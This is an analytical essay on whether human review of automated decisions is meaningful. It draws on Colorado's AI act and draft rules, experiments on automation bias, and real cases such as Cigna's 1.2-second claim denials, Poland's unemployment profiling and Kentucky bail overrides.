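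These records could expose a bad review more easily than prove a good one. A record that the file was open for four seconds is strong evidence of a bad review, but a record of 20 minutes doesn't show that the reviewer read it. The draft required a record of the evidence *available* to the reviewer, which may differ from what the reviewer read. In *Making review rights usable*, a Contestability comment filed in October, Kerry Thornhill proposed records of what reviewers "actually considered". Those would be better, though they would still rely largely on the reviewer's own account.

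The draft also provided that a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful", but it had no comparable indicator for a reviewer who upholds the decision. The problem is worse in one of its examples, where a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, then confirms the refusal without a substantive review of the underlying evidence. This may be sensible for a shop card, but it is difficult to reconcile with a statute that requires reviewers to consider primary evidence, and a reviewer who stops after confirming that the software worked as designed is arguably defaulting to it.

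A company could get better evidence by hiding the software's output from reviewers in a random half of cases. Only rejected applicants request a review, so the company would have to mix in accepted applications to keep reviewers from knowing the original decision. If reviewers rejected the same kinds of applicants about equally often with and without the output, they probably weren't defaulting to it. Neither the act nor the August draft requires a test like this.

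Crenshaw argued that even the interim draft was too prescriptive, because the statute requires only review by a trained person with the authority to override the decision. That summary omits most of the definition: the primary evidence, the information about the output, and the ban on defaulting to the output.

The phrase "commercially reasonable" could weaken the right further. The August draft listed seven factors for judging whether review was reasonable, including the harm, the cost and the company's size, and put the burden of proof on the company. It presumed that review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. In its example, a property manager refuses to renew a tenant's lease partly because of rental violations that an investigation had cleared the tenant of. The manager would have to review the tenant's evidence unless this was technically or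 financially impossible or couldn't change the result.

### Summaries and spreadsheets

The act's exclusions also depend on the human's role. The act doesn't treat spreadsheets as ADMT if they "require human analysis" and use no machine learning, foundation models or large language models. For example, a landlord can total applicants' points in a spreadsheet and then analyse the results. The exclusion probably doesn't apply if the spreadsheet automatically refuses everyone below a certain total, because nobody has to analyse the totals.

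Another exclusion covers a tool used "solely" for tasks such as summarising, translating, drafting or presenting information "for human review of administrative processing". The "of" may be a typo for "or", which would make more sense and would widen the exclusion. The department repeats the phrase in its notice without explaining it.

Suppose a language model summarizes a tenant's 40-page file in one paragraph for the letting agent. The paragraph opens with three late payments but omits 33 on-time payments and a letter from the bank accepting blame for the delays. Every sentence is true, and the paragraph contains no score or recommendation. The agent reads only the paragraph and refuses the lease.

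Two of the act's exclusions might apply, and they can lead to different results. The exclusion for summarising tools has no exception for influential summaries, so the landlord could argue that the tool isn't ADMT at all. The other, from the definition of a consequential decision, covers summaries for human review only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation, "or other inference" that materially influences the outcome. The Colorado Department of Law proposed defining "other inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. Describing the tenant as "unreliable" in the paragraph would be a characterisation, so the landlord would find it harder to claim that the tool only summarised.

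A summary that influences the agent only through its selection of facts probably isn't covered. The tenant's best argument is that selecting evidence goes beyond "solely" summarising, but every summary leaves things out. The department also states in its notice that the output of such tools falls outside "materially influence" because it isn't ADMT output. The presumption mentions outputs that screen the data a decision-maker sees, but it can apply only if the tool is ADMT.

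This seems like a serious gap, because a one-sided summary can influence an agent as much as a score can, and it is harder for the agent to notice what is missing. The tenant is also unlikely to find out, since the act does not require a landlord who relies on the exclusion to mention the software.

### The xAI lawsuit and the case for the rewrite

xAI, the developer of the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general in federal court on 9 April 2026, claiming that the 2024 act was unconstitutional, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* recounts. The federal government moved to join the case two weeks later. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that it had never before intervened in a challenge to state AI regulation. The Justice Department argued that the act violated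 the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

The argument is not about human involvement, and the rewrite removed much of what it challenged. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* says the new act's omissions include the duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and mandatory risk-management programmes. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the litigation was continuing and enforcement was suspended. The suspension mattered because the old act's duties were due to begin six months before its repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the 2024 act "never implemented".

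Supporters of the rewrite can point out that it costs companies much less and still covers decisions in which a person has the final word. Colorado's law now has a broad scope and fairly light duties. Companies can meet the duty to tell people in advance by posting a prominent public notice, and they owe a more detailed explanation only after an adverse outcome. California's rules have a narrower scope but, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, go further by requiring an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions. The disadvantage of Colorado's approach is that the act no longer requires companies to look for discrimination beforehand, although people do learn more about decisions that went against them.

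Both sides were still unhappy with the draft rules at the hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups said the rules conflicted with existing laws and left too little time to comply. EPIC, a privacy organisation, called the rules a positive step but testified that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

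Enforcement may be the bigger problem. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure and review duties, and until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to correct a fixable violation, unless it was knowing or repeated. The department said before adopting the rules that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The $46,190 the legislature gave it for the first fiscal year, based on an estimated need for 0.4 of an extra full-time employee, won't pay for many investigations into whether reviewers actually read the files.

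## Experiments on how well people check automated advice

Most of the legal tests described so far assume that a reviewer with the right training, information and authority will notice wrong outputs reasonably often. Psychologists began testing that assumption in the 1990s, when computers that gave advice were spreading through cockpits and control rooms. In the standard experiment, people do a task with an aid that is occasionally wrong, and researchers compare their mistakes with those of people who do the same task without the aid.

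Experiments on how well people check automated advice count two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinical work. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the software didn't prompt them, as when a recruiter overlooks a forged certificate because the software didn't flag it. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a recruiter rejects a well-qualified applicant because of a low score.

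### The flight simulator study

Later experiments followed the model of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. The researchers gave 80 students a simulated flight task that involved monitoring gauges. Half of the students also had a computer that announced events and recommended responses. Those students knew that the gauges were always right and that the computer was very reliable but not perfect.

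Students who had the computer missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time. The students without the computer received no recommendations, so the two groups can be compared only on missed events.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. They attributed both kinds of error mainly to people shifting their attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling when they have other things to do. According to the summary of the review in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people skip independent checks most often under heavy mental load. Both experts and beginners made these errors, and neither training nor instructions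 to verify the output reliably prevented them.

Many newer studies compare people who receive good advice with people who receive bad advice, but have no group that works without advice. These studies can measure how much the quality of the advice matters, but not whether people would have done better on their own.

### Why checking can get worse as software gets better

Rare errors are easier to miss. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a target object. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer whose software is wrong once in a hundred cases is in a similar position, although reading a tenant's file isn't the same as scanning an image.

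Checking also takes effort, and the better the software, the less often that effort is worthwhile. Dell'Acqua presents a simple model of this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A job candidate is either good or bad, and a machine gives the recruiter a signal *s* between 0 and 1. The signal has density *a s*^(*a*−1) for good candidates and *a*(1−*s*)^(*a*−1) for bad ones, so a higher *a* means a more precise machine. The recruiter can accept what the signal suggests or spend effort *C* to find out the truth. If a correct decision is worth 1, a rational recruiter checks only when the probability that the candidate is good lies between *C* and 1−*C*.

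If half of the candidates are good and *C* is 0.1, the model gives these results:

| Precision *a* | Machine's own error rate | Cases the recruiter checks | Errors left after review | Machine's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 80% | 1.0% | 96% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 41% | 1.6% | 88% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 20% | 1.1% | 82% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10% | 0.7% | 79% |

In this model, halving the machine's error rate from 25 to 12.5 percent makes the final decisions slightly worse, because the recruiter stops checking about half of the cases they used to check. After that, better machines lead to better decisions again, but the recruiter catches a shrinking share of the remaining errors. The recruiter skips checks because most aren't worth the effort, not out of bias or laziness. Yet someone who sensibly checks one case in ten would still fail a legal test that requires a real review of every case. Checking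 always reveals the truth in the model, which makes review look better than it is.

Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each review 44 résumés for a software engineering job. He asked them to judge only the applicants' mathematical ability, for which he had real test scores. He randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, a lower-quality AI, a high-quality AI or a perfect one, and the recruiters knew which kind they had. Compared with recruiters who had worse AI, those with better AI spent less time on each résumé, accepted the AI's choice automatically more often, and were less accurate.

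These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. They improved on the weaker AI's advice, but with the best AI they did worse than inexperienced colleagues. An alert reviewer can therefore do harm when the software is already right. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins asks whether it may sometimes be better for the human to be asleep.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found a much smaller loss of effort among online participants classifying statements as true or false. Participants tried less hard when the AI was confident, but this barely affected the quality of their own information. Their bigger mistake was trusting that information too much, which is the opposite of automation bias. They would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI's confident predictions.

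The best arrangement in that experiment let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest. Showing people the AI's prediction in those cases barely improved accuracy. The experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best division of work would be negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. However, unlike fact-checking, decisions about whom to hire or lend to often have no known right answer.

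### Older evidence that people don't always defer

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that, on average, the combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. According to Wilson and colleagues, the losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combinations also tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people.

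The averages in the meta-analysis don't show that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, as Wilson and colleagues infer, because a better model also raises the standard of comparison. Suppose an AI system's accuracy improves from 80 to 95 percent, and the accuracy of a person using it rises from 85 to 90. The person was five points more accurate than the system alone and is now five points less accurate, yet more of the decisions are right. The meta-analysis is better evidence that a legislature can't assume a reviewer will improve on the software.

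Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer to algorithms in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants gave an algorithm's advice no more weight than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, although other researchers often cite the second as evidence that officials defer selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the civil servants had become more careful after a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

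The choice of participants seems to affect whether a study finds automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. The four that didn't all used experts on tasks that resembled their work, while five of the nine that did used online workers who had little reason to check anything carefully.

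### Hiring and lending professionals

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on decisions similar to those these laws cover. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done timed addition and played a game about repaying money. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well in these tasks.

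One group of 460 decided without AI recommendations. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The professionals could see how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, and the researchers had warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

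The warning made no apparent difference, since the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those advised by the fair AI showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians. The research centre's EU Policy Lab (2025), which published the results, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

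Yet these professionals didn't defer much to the AI. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to follow software, rather than automation bias. It seems that a reviewer can ignore most of the software's recommendations and still pass on its discrimination.

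The researchers also conclude that professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. But a manager who prefers men will often agree with software that favors men, even without looking at its recommendations. The results suggest that something like this happened, because personal preferences influenced choices about as much with AI as without it.

The payment scheme makes the experiment harder to apply to the law. The generic AI was more accurate than the fair one, at 91 percent against 85 in the hiring task. People who followed it may therefore have been trying to earn the reward rather than deferring to a machine. Real employers create similar incentives. In interviews with 13 of the participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when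 to override a recommendation, and complained that they never found out which decisions had been right.

### Doctors checking a language model's work

Medical trials test error detection more directly, because experts can usually agree on whether a diagnosis is right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the patients.

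The physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The second group also chose the right diagnosis less often, in 76.1 percent of cases compared with 90.5 percent. These averages include the three patients for whom the advice was sound. If the whole loss came from the other three, the adjusted difference in reasoning scores for those patients was about 28 points. That is a large effect given that only about 70 percent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because every physician had access to AI advice, the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

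*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment with 259 hospital clinicians, whose accuracy was 66 percent without AI and 56 percent when they saw an inaccurate prediction. In an American experiment published in 2023, clinicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 73 percent to 61.7 percent, when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* also reports the 61.7 percent figure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice also pushed accuracy below the unaided level, although correct advice helped a great deal.

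Checking a finished text may be harder still. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors properly. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the erroneous drafts. The study was small, but the task closely resembles ordinary office work in which an employee approves text written by software.

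Human review works much better in some other settings. *For the record*, a review of research on automated clinical documentation, reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. The paper also notes that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing. A one-sided summary of a tenant's file, which Colorado's act may not cover, poses the same difficulty.

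Clinicians can also be too reluctant to accept good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on a trial in which a language model raised a red alert when it classified a clinician's entry as wrong or harmful. An expert panel examined 1,000 of these cases and rated about 92 percent of the model's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5 percent of cases, and the panel considered their decisions unjustified in 71.6 percent.

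People may tend to leave things as they are, which would explain why these findings seem to conflict with the study of patient messages. In that study, the AI's draft was already on the screen, so doing nothing meant accepting it, whereas in the primary care trial it meant keeping the clinician's own plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that fits this explanation, in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If the explanation is right, a hiring tool that marks candidates as rejected until a recruiter clicks to restore them is more likely to lead to errors than one that shows its recommendation after the recruiter has decided.

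### Remedies that researchers have tested

Making people commit to a judgement before they see the advice is the best-known remedy. It is one of several techniques, called cognitive forcing, that interrupt automatic acceptance. In a 2021 experiment with 199 online participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues had some people decide first, made others wait for the advice, and gave a third group the advice only on request. Taken together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong recommendations than designs that only explained the advice. But participants disliked the designs that worked best.

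The results for professionals are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing techniques failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which forcing made automation bias worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images and could revise their estimates after seeing the AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25 percent threshold to the same side as the AI's. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

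The pathologists' paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7 percent (38 of 560 assessments). The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice doesn't prevent this kind of error, but it leaves a record that could help a company rebut Colorado's presumption.

*Tool to Teammate* compared the two orders in a trial with 70 clinicians. They scored about 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when they gave theirs first, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Both groups did better than clinicians using conventional resources, who scored about 75 percent. The trial measured overall accuracy rather than how often clinicians caught planted mistakes, so judging first could still help them catch more.

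Some evidence supports requiring reviewers to give reasons. In a follow-up to the flight simulator study, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer omission and commission errors. But justifying oneself to another person is more demanding than filling in a form, where a reviewer can copy the software's reasons. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites evidence that making users consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduces over-reliance, and warns that too much friction can lower performance. The written justifications in Colorado's August draft might therefore help, though more by making reviewers accountable than by adding paperwork.

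Planting known errors among real outputs is promising but has hardly been tried on the kind of reviewer these laws concern. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues exposed some of their 24 participants to rare failures of an automated aid during training for a simulated process-control task. These participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though the training didn't eliminate insufficient checking. Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans, and a lender could similarly plant faulty refusals among the decisions its staff review.

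Another option is to withhold the software's advice when that advice is uncertain. In the experiment with 259 clinicians, this raised accuracy from 56 percent back to 64 percent, close to the unaided level. But clinicians who learned that the AI had withheld its advice missed 18 percent more diagnoses and 35 percent more treatments than clinicians who had no AI. They may have taken the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would be an omission error.

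### Authority, training, information and time

Almost every legal test includes the reviewer's authority, but none of these experiments varied it. Participants could nearly always reject the advice without asking anyone, and many still followed wrong advice, which is good evidence that authority isn't sufficient. The experiments don't show how much worse reviewers do when they need a manager's permission or expect trouble for disagreeing. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends that researchers randomise how AI recommendations appear to recruiters, and measure decision time and correction rates. Researchers could also randomise the reviewer's authority.

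Researchers have studied training and experience more, with mixed results. The 20-hour course in Pakistan didn't protect physicians from flawed advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point had about 60 percent lower odds of following an incorrect AI recommendation than members of the general public. This might be due to their training or to the kind of person who attends a military academy.

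Experience in the task seems to help. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8 percent of the time, compared with 45.5 percent for the most experienced. Even the most experienced did much worse than when the suggestion was correct, when they were right 82.3 percent of the time. A law that asks for a "qualified" reviewer might therefore get better review by requiring experience in making the decision than by requiring a course about AI, although neither would be enough.

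Information about the software often doesn't help. The warning about discrimination had no visible effect on the hiring and lending professionals, and explanations raised the accuracy of clinicians who saw biased predictions from 61.7 percent to 63.9 percent, which wasn't statistically significant. In five experiments with 731 participants, cited by *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task from scratch. A recruiter can check "Rejected because no driving licence is on file" just by looking for the licence, but checking "Rejected because of low predicted reliability" takes at least as much effort as assessing the applicant from scratch, however much detail the explanation gives about the model.

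Time and workload plausibly affect how well people check automated advice, but they have the least direct evidence. Under time pressure, the pathologists' rate of automation bias stayed at about 7 percent and the resulting errors were larger, though the numbers were too small for more than a descriptive comparison. The older finding that people check less under heavy mental load suggests that a limit on cases per day would help, but none of these experiments tested one. A regulator would also have no experimental basis for setting a minimum time per file, such as two minutes.

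## Records of human review in real decisions

Participants in an experiment know that someone is studying them, and most judge no more than a few dozen cases. An insurer or a benefits office can process hundreds of thousands, and its software often logs how many outputs the staff changed and how long their reviews took. These logs record what people do at work, but they rarely contain the right answer to each case, so it is hard to tell whether the staff reviewed the cases well.

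### Poland's unemployment profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that the software scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and education, came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. About a third of people were placed in the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes, and they had no right of appeal.

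Counsellors could change the profile that the software assigned. According to labour ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite, they did so in 0.58 percent of cases, although 49.3 percent of counsellors had done it at least once. The two figures are compatible because each counsellor had many clients, with an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014. If counsellors profiled each person once, a rate of 0.58 percent amounts to about 1.4 changed profiles per counsellor.

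Changing a profile took more effort than accepting it. The counsellor had to type a justification, the software warned that it recorded every change, and the ministry could check them later. Counsellors also had little time. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds per question, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less.

Counsellors could also influence the result by choosing which preset answer to enter, and the ministry advised them not to show the options to the person being interviewed. The list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem, she thought, was the lack of an address. Another strategy was to make sure that the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. A counsellor who steers the answers has no need to change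 the output, so the 0.58 percent understates how much people influenced the profiles and makes their review look more like rubber-stamping than it was. This influence didn't necessarily help the unemployed, who couldn't see or correct what the counsellor had entered.

Poland's government withdrew the system after the Constitutional Tribunal found that it violated data protection standards. The ruling rested on procedural grounds, so it didn't settle whether the counsellors' review was genuine.

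### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on internal records from the American health insurer Cigna. The company used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check claims for certain tests and treatments. If the diagnosis on a claim wasn't on the list for that procedure, the system marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed off. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken around 4,000 hours at two minutes per claim.

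The average would also be 1.2 seconds per claim if the doctors had spent two minutes on one claim in a hundred and left the other 99 unreviewed. A former Cigna doctor described signing denials in batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. In July, Cigna (2023) publicly complained of an "inaccurate portrayal" of the process. In a longer reply, Cigna said that it used PxDx only after treatment and only for about 50 low-cost procedures. It said the process merely matched codes, without algorithms or AI, and that medical directors reviewed the claims whose codes didn't match. It added that 94 percent of the claims in the process were paid automatically.

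The 94 percent of claims that never reached a doctor are not evidence of how doctors reviewed the rest. In its reply, Cigna also didn't say how long a doctor spent on a mismatch or how often one decided to pay. Cigna's better argument is that a doctor may have little to add when the only question is whether two codes match. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the team that built the system, told ProPublica that manual review of each denial would be an "administrative hassle". That is a reason to automate the denials openly, but it doesn't justify sending patients a letter signed by a doctor who hasn't read their file.

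Human review doesn't always correct a bad decision, even when the reviewer opens the file. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor reviewed the case on appeal and upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test had just found one. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

### The lawsuit and the new state laws

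Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, allowed part of the case to continue. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna read this as letting an algorithm decide, in the court's words, "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge held that this reading conflicted with the plain language of the plans. He also considered a California law under which only a licensed clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that, at 1.2 seconds per request, the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

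These rulings concern what the patients alleged, which the judge had to assume was true. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because, Courthouse News reports, the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to those benefits. He also found that PxDx had not processed the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs. Cigna presented evidence that it sends a separate letter after every PxDx denial and had sent none to these three. They had no evidence to the contrary, and patients would probably have no way to get any.

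In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. Whether PxDx counts as AI hardly matters here, since the test under both the plans and the California law is who made the decision.

The case began in 2023 but is still at an early stage. One of the three plaintiffs whose claims had survived withdrew in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, reports that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. It proposes that the plaintiffs apply to represent a wider class of patients by 29 October and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

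Several states have since passed laws about insurers' use of software. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and leaves that decision to a licensed clinician. "Other software tools" is broad enough that an insurer would gain little by calling its system simple code matching. Since September 2025, Texas has barred reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Nebraska's law, from January 2026, only prevents AI from being the "sole basis" for a denial, a phrase that has the same weakness as "solely". Arizona's law, from July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

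An insurer can comply with these four laws in name only, and none of them sets a minimum time per case. Federal law on employee benefits also limits their reach by displacing many state rules for plans that employers fund themselves.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let a similar case against UnitedHealth proceed on contract claims. The families of elderly patients allege that the insurer relied on a program called nH Predict to cut short the patients' nursing care, although plan documents promised that clinical staff would decide. UnitedHealth says that the program only guides care and that doctors make the coverage decisions. The complaint alleges that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than the rest, so the reversal rate can't be applied to all denials.

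### What an override rate can prove

Suppose the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong outputs, and mistakenly changes a share *f* of the right ones. The override rate, the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes, is then

*e·d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*.

An organisation usually knows only the total. Very different reviewers can produce almost the same one, as these two sets of 10,000 cases show:

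| | Poor review, weaker software | Good review, better software |
|---|---|---|
| Software's error rate *e* | 5% | 0.5% |
| Share of errors the reviewer corrects *d* | 10% | 90% |
| Share of right outputs changed by mistake *f* | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Errors corrected | 50 of 500 | 45 of 50 |
| Right outputs changed by mistake | 19 | 20 |
| **Override rate** | **0.69%** | **0.65%** |
| Wrong decisions left after review | 469 | 25 |

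The poor reviewer has a slightly higher override rate but leaves almost 19 times as many wrong decisions uncorrected. A regulator who saw only the override rates couldn't tell which organisation to investigate.

The override rate is more useful alongside an independent estimate of the software's error rate, because the share of errors that reviewers corrected can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If 5 percent of Poland's profiles were wrong, formal changes corrected at most 12 percent of those errors, and if 20 percent were wrong, at most 3 percent. Either figure would be strong evidence of poor review. But nobody has established how many profiles were wrong, and it isn't obvious what a "right" profile would be for someone whose main obstacle wasn't on the list.

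A high override rate shows that reviewers are willing to disagree with the software, but not that their changes improve decisions. If reviewers change 30 percent of outputs and the software is wrong in only 10 percent of cases, they override a correct output in at least 20 percent of all cases.

### Judges who override towards detention

Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The law made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that 90 percent of defendants would have been released immediately without money bail if judges had followed the recommendations. Judges released only 29 percent that way at the first bail decision.

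Nobody could call that rubber-stamping. But the overrides mostly made the outcome harsher, and Alex Albright found in a 2019 study of the same reform that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. (Setting money bail doesn't always mean detention, since some defendants can pay.)

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested whether judges improve decisions by overriding an algorithm's recommendations. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so they used statistical methods designed for this problem. They estimated that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

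Other evidence favours human judgment over the algorithm. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw the risk assessment in some cases and not in others. Seeing it didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's bail decisions, but following the algorithm alone would have been less accurate than the judge. The two studies covered different places and tools, so both can be right, and an override rate alone wouldn't have shown either result.

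Incentives probably explain part of the contrast between Kentucky and Poland, because people in both places seem to have chosen the option that was safer for them. A judge may face public blame if a defendant they release commits a serious crime, but few people hear about a defendant who was detained unnecessarily. In Poland, the ministry could see the profiles that counsellors changed, and nobody was likely to ask about the ones they left alone.

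### An accidental test in Allegheny County

The most encouraging record comes from child welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 a program has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor approves an override.

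For a time, a technical fault made the program miscalculate some inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the program, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

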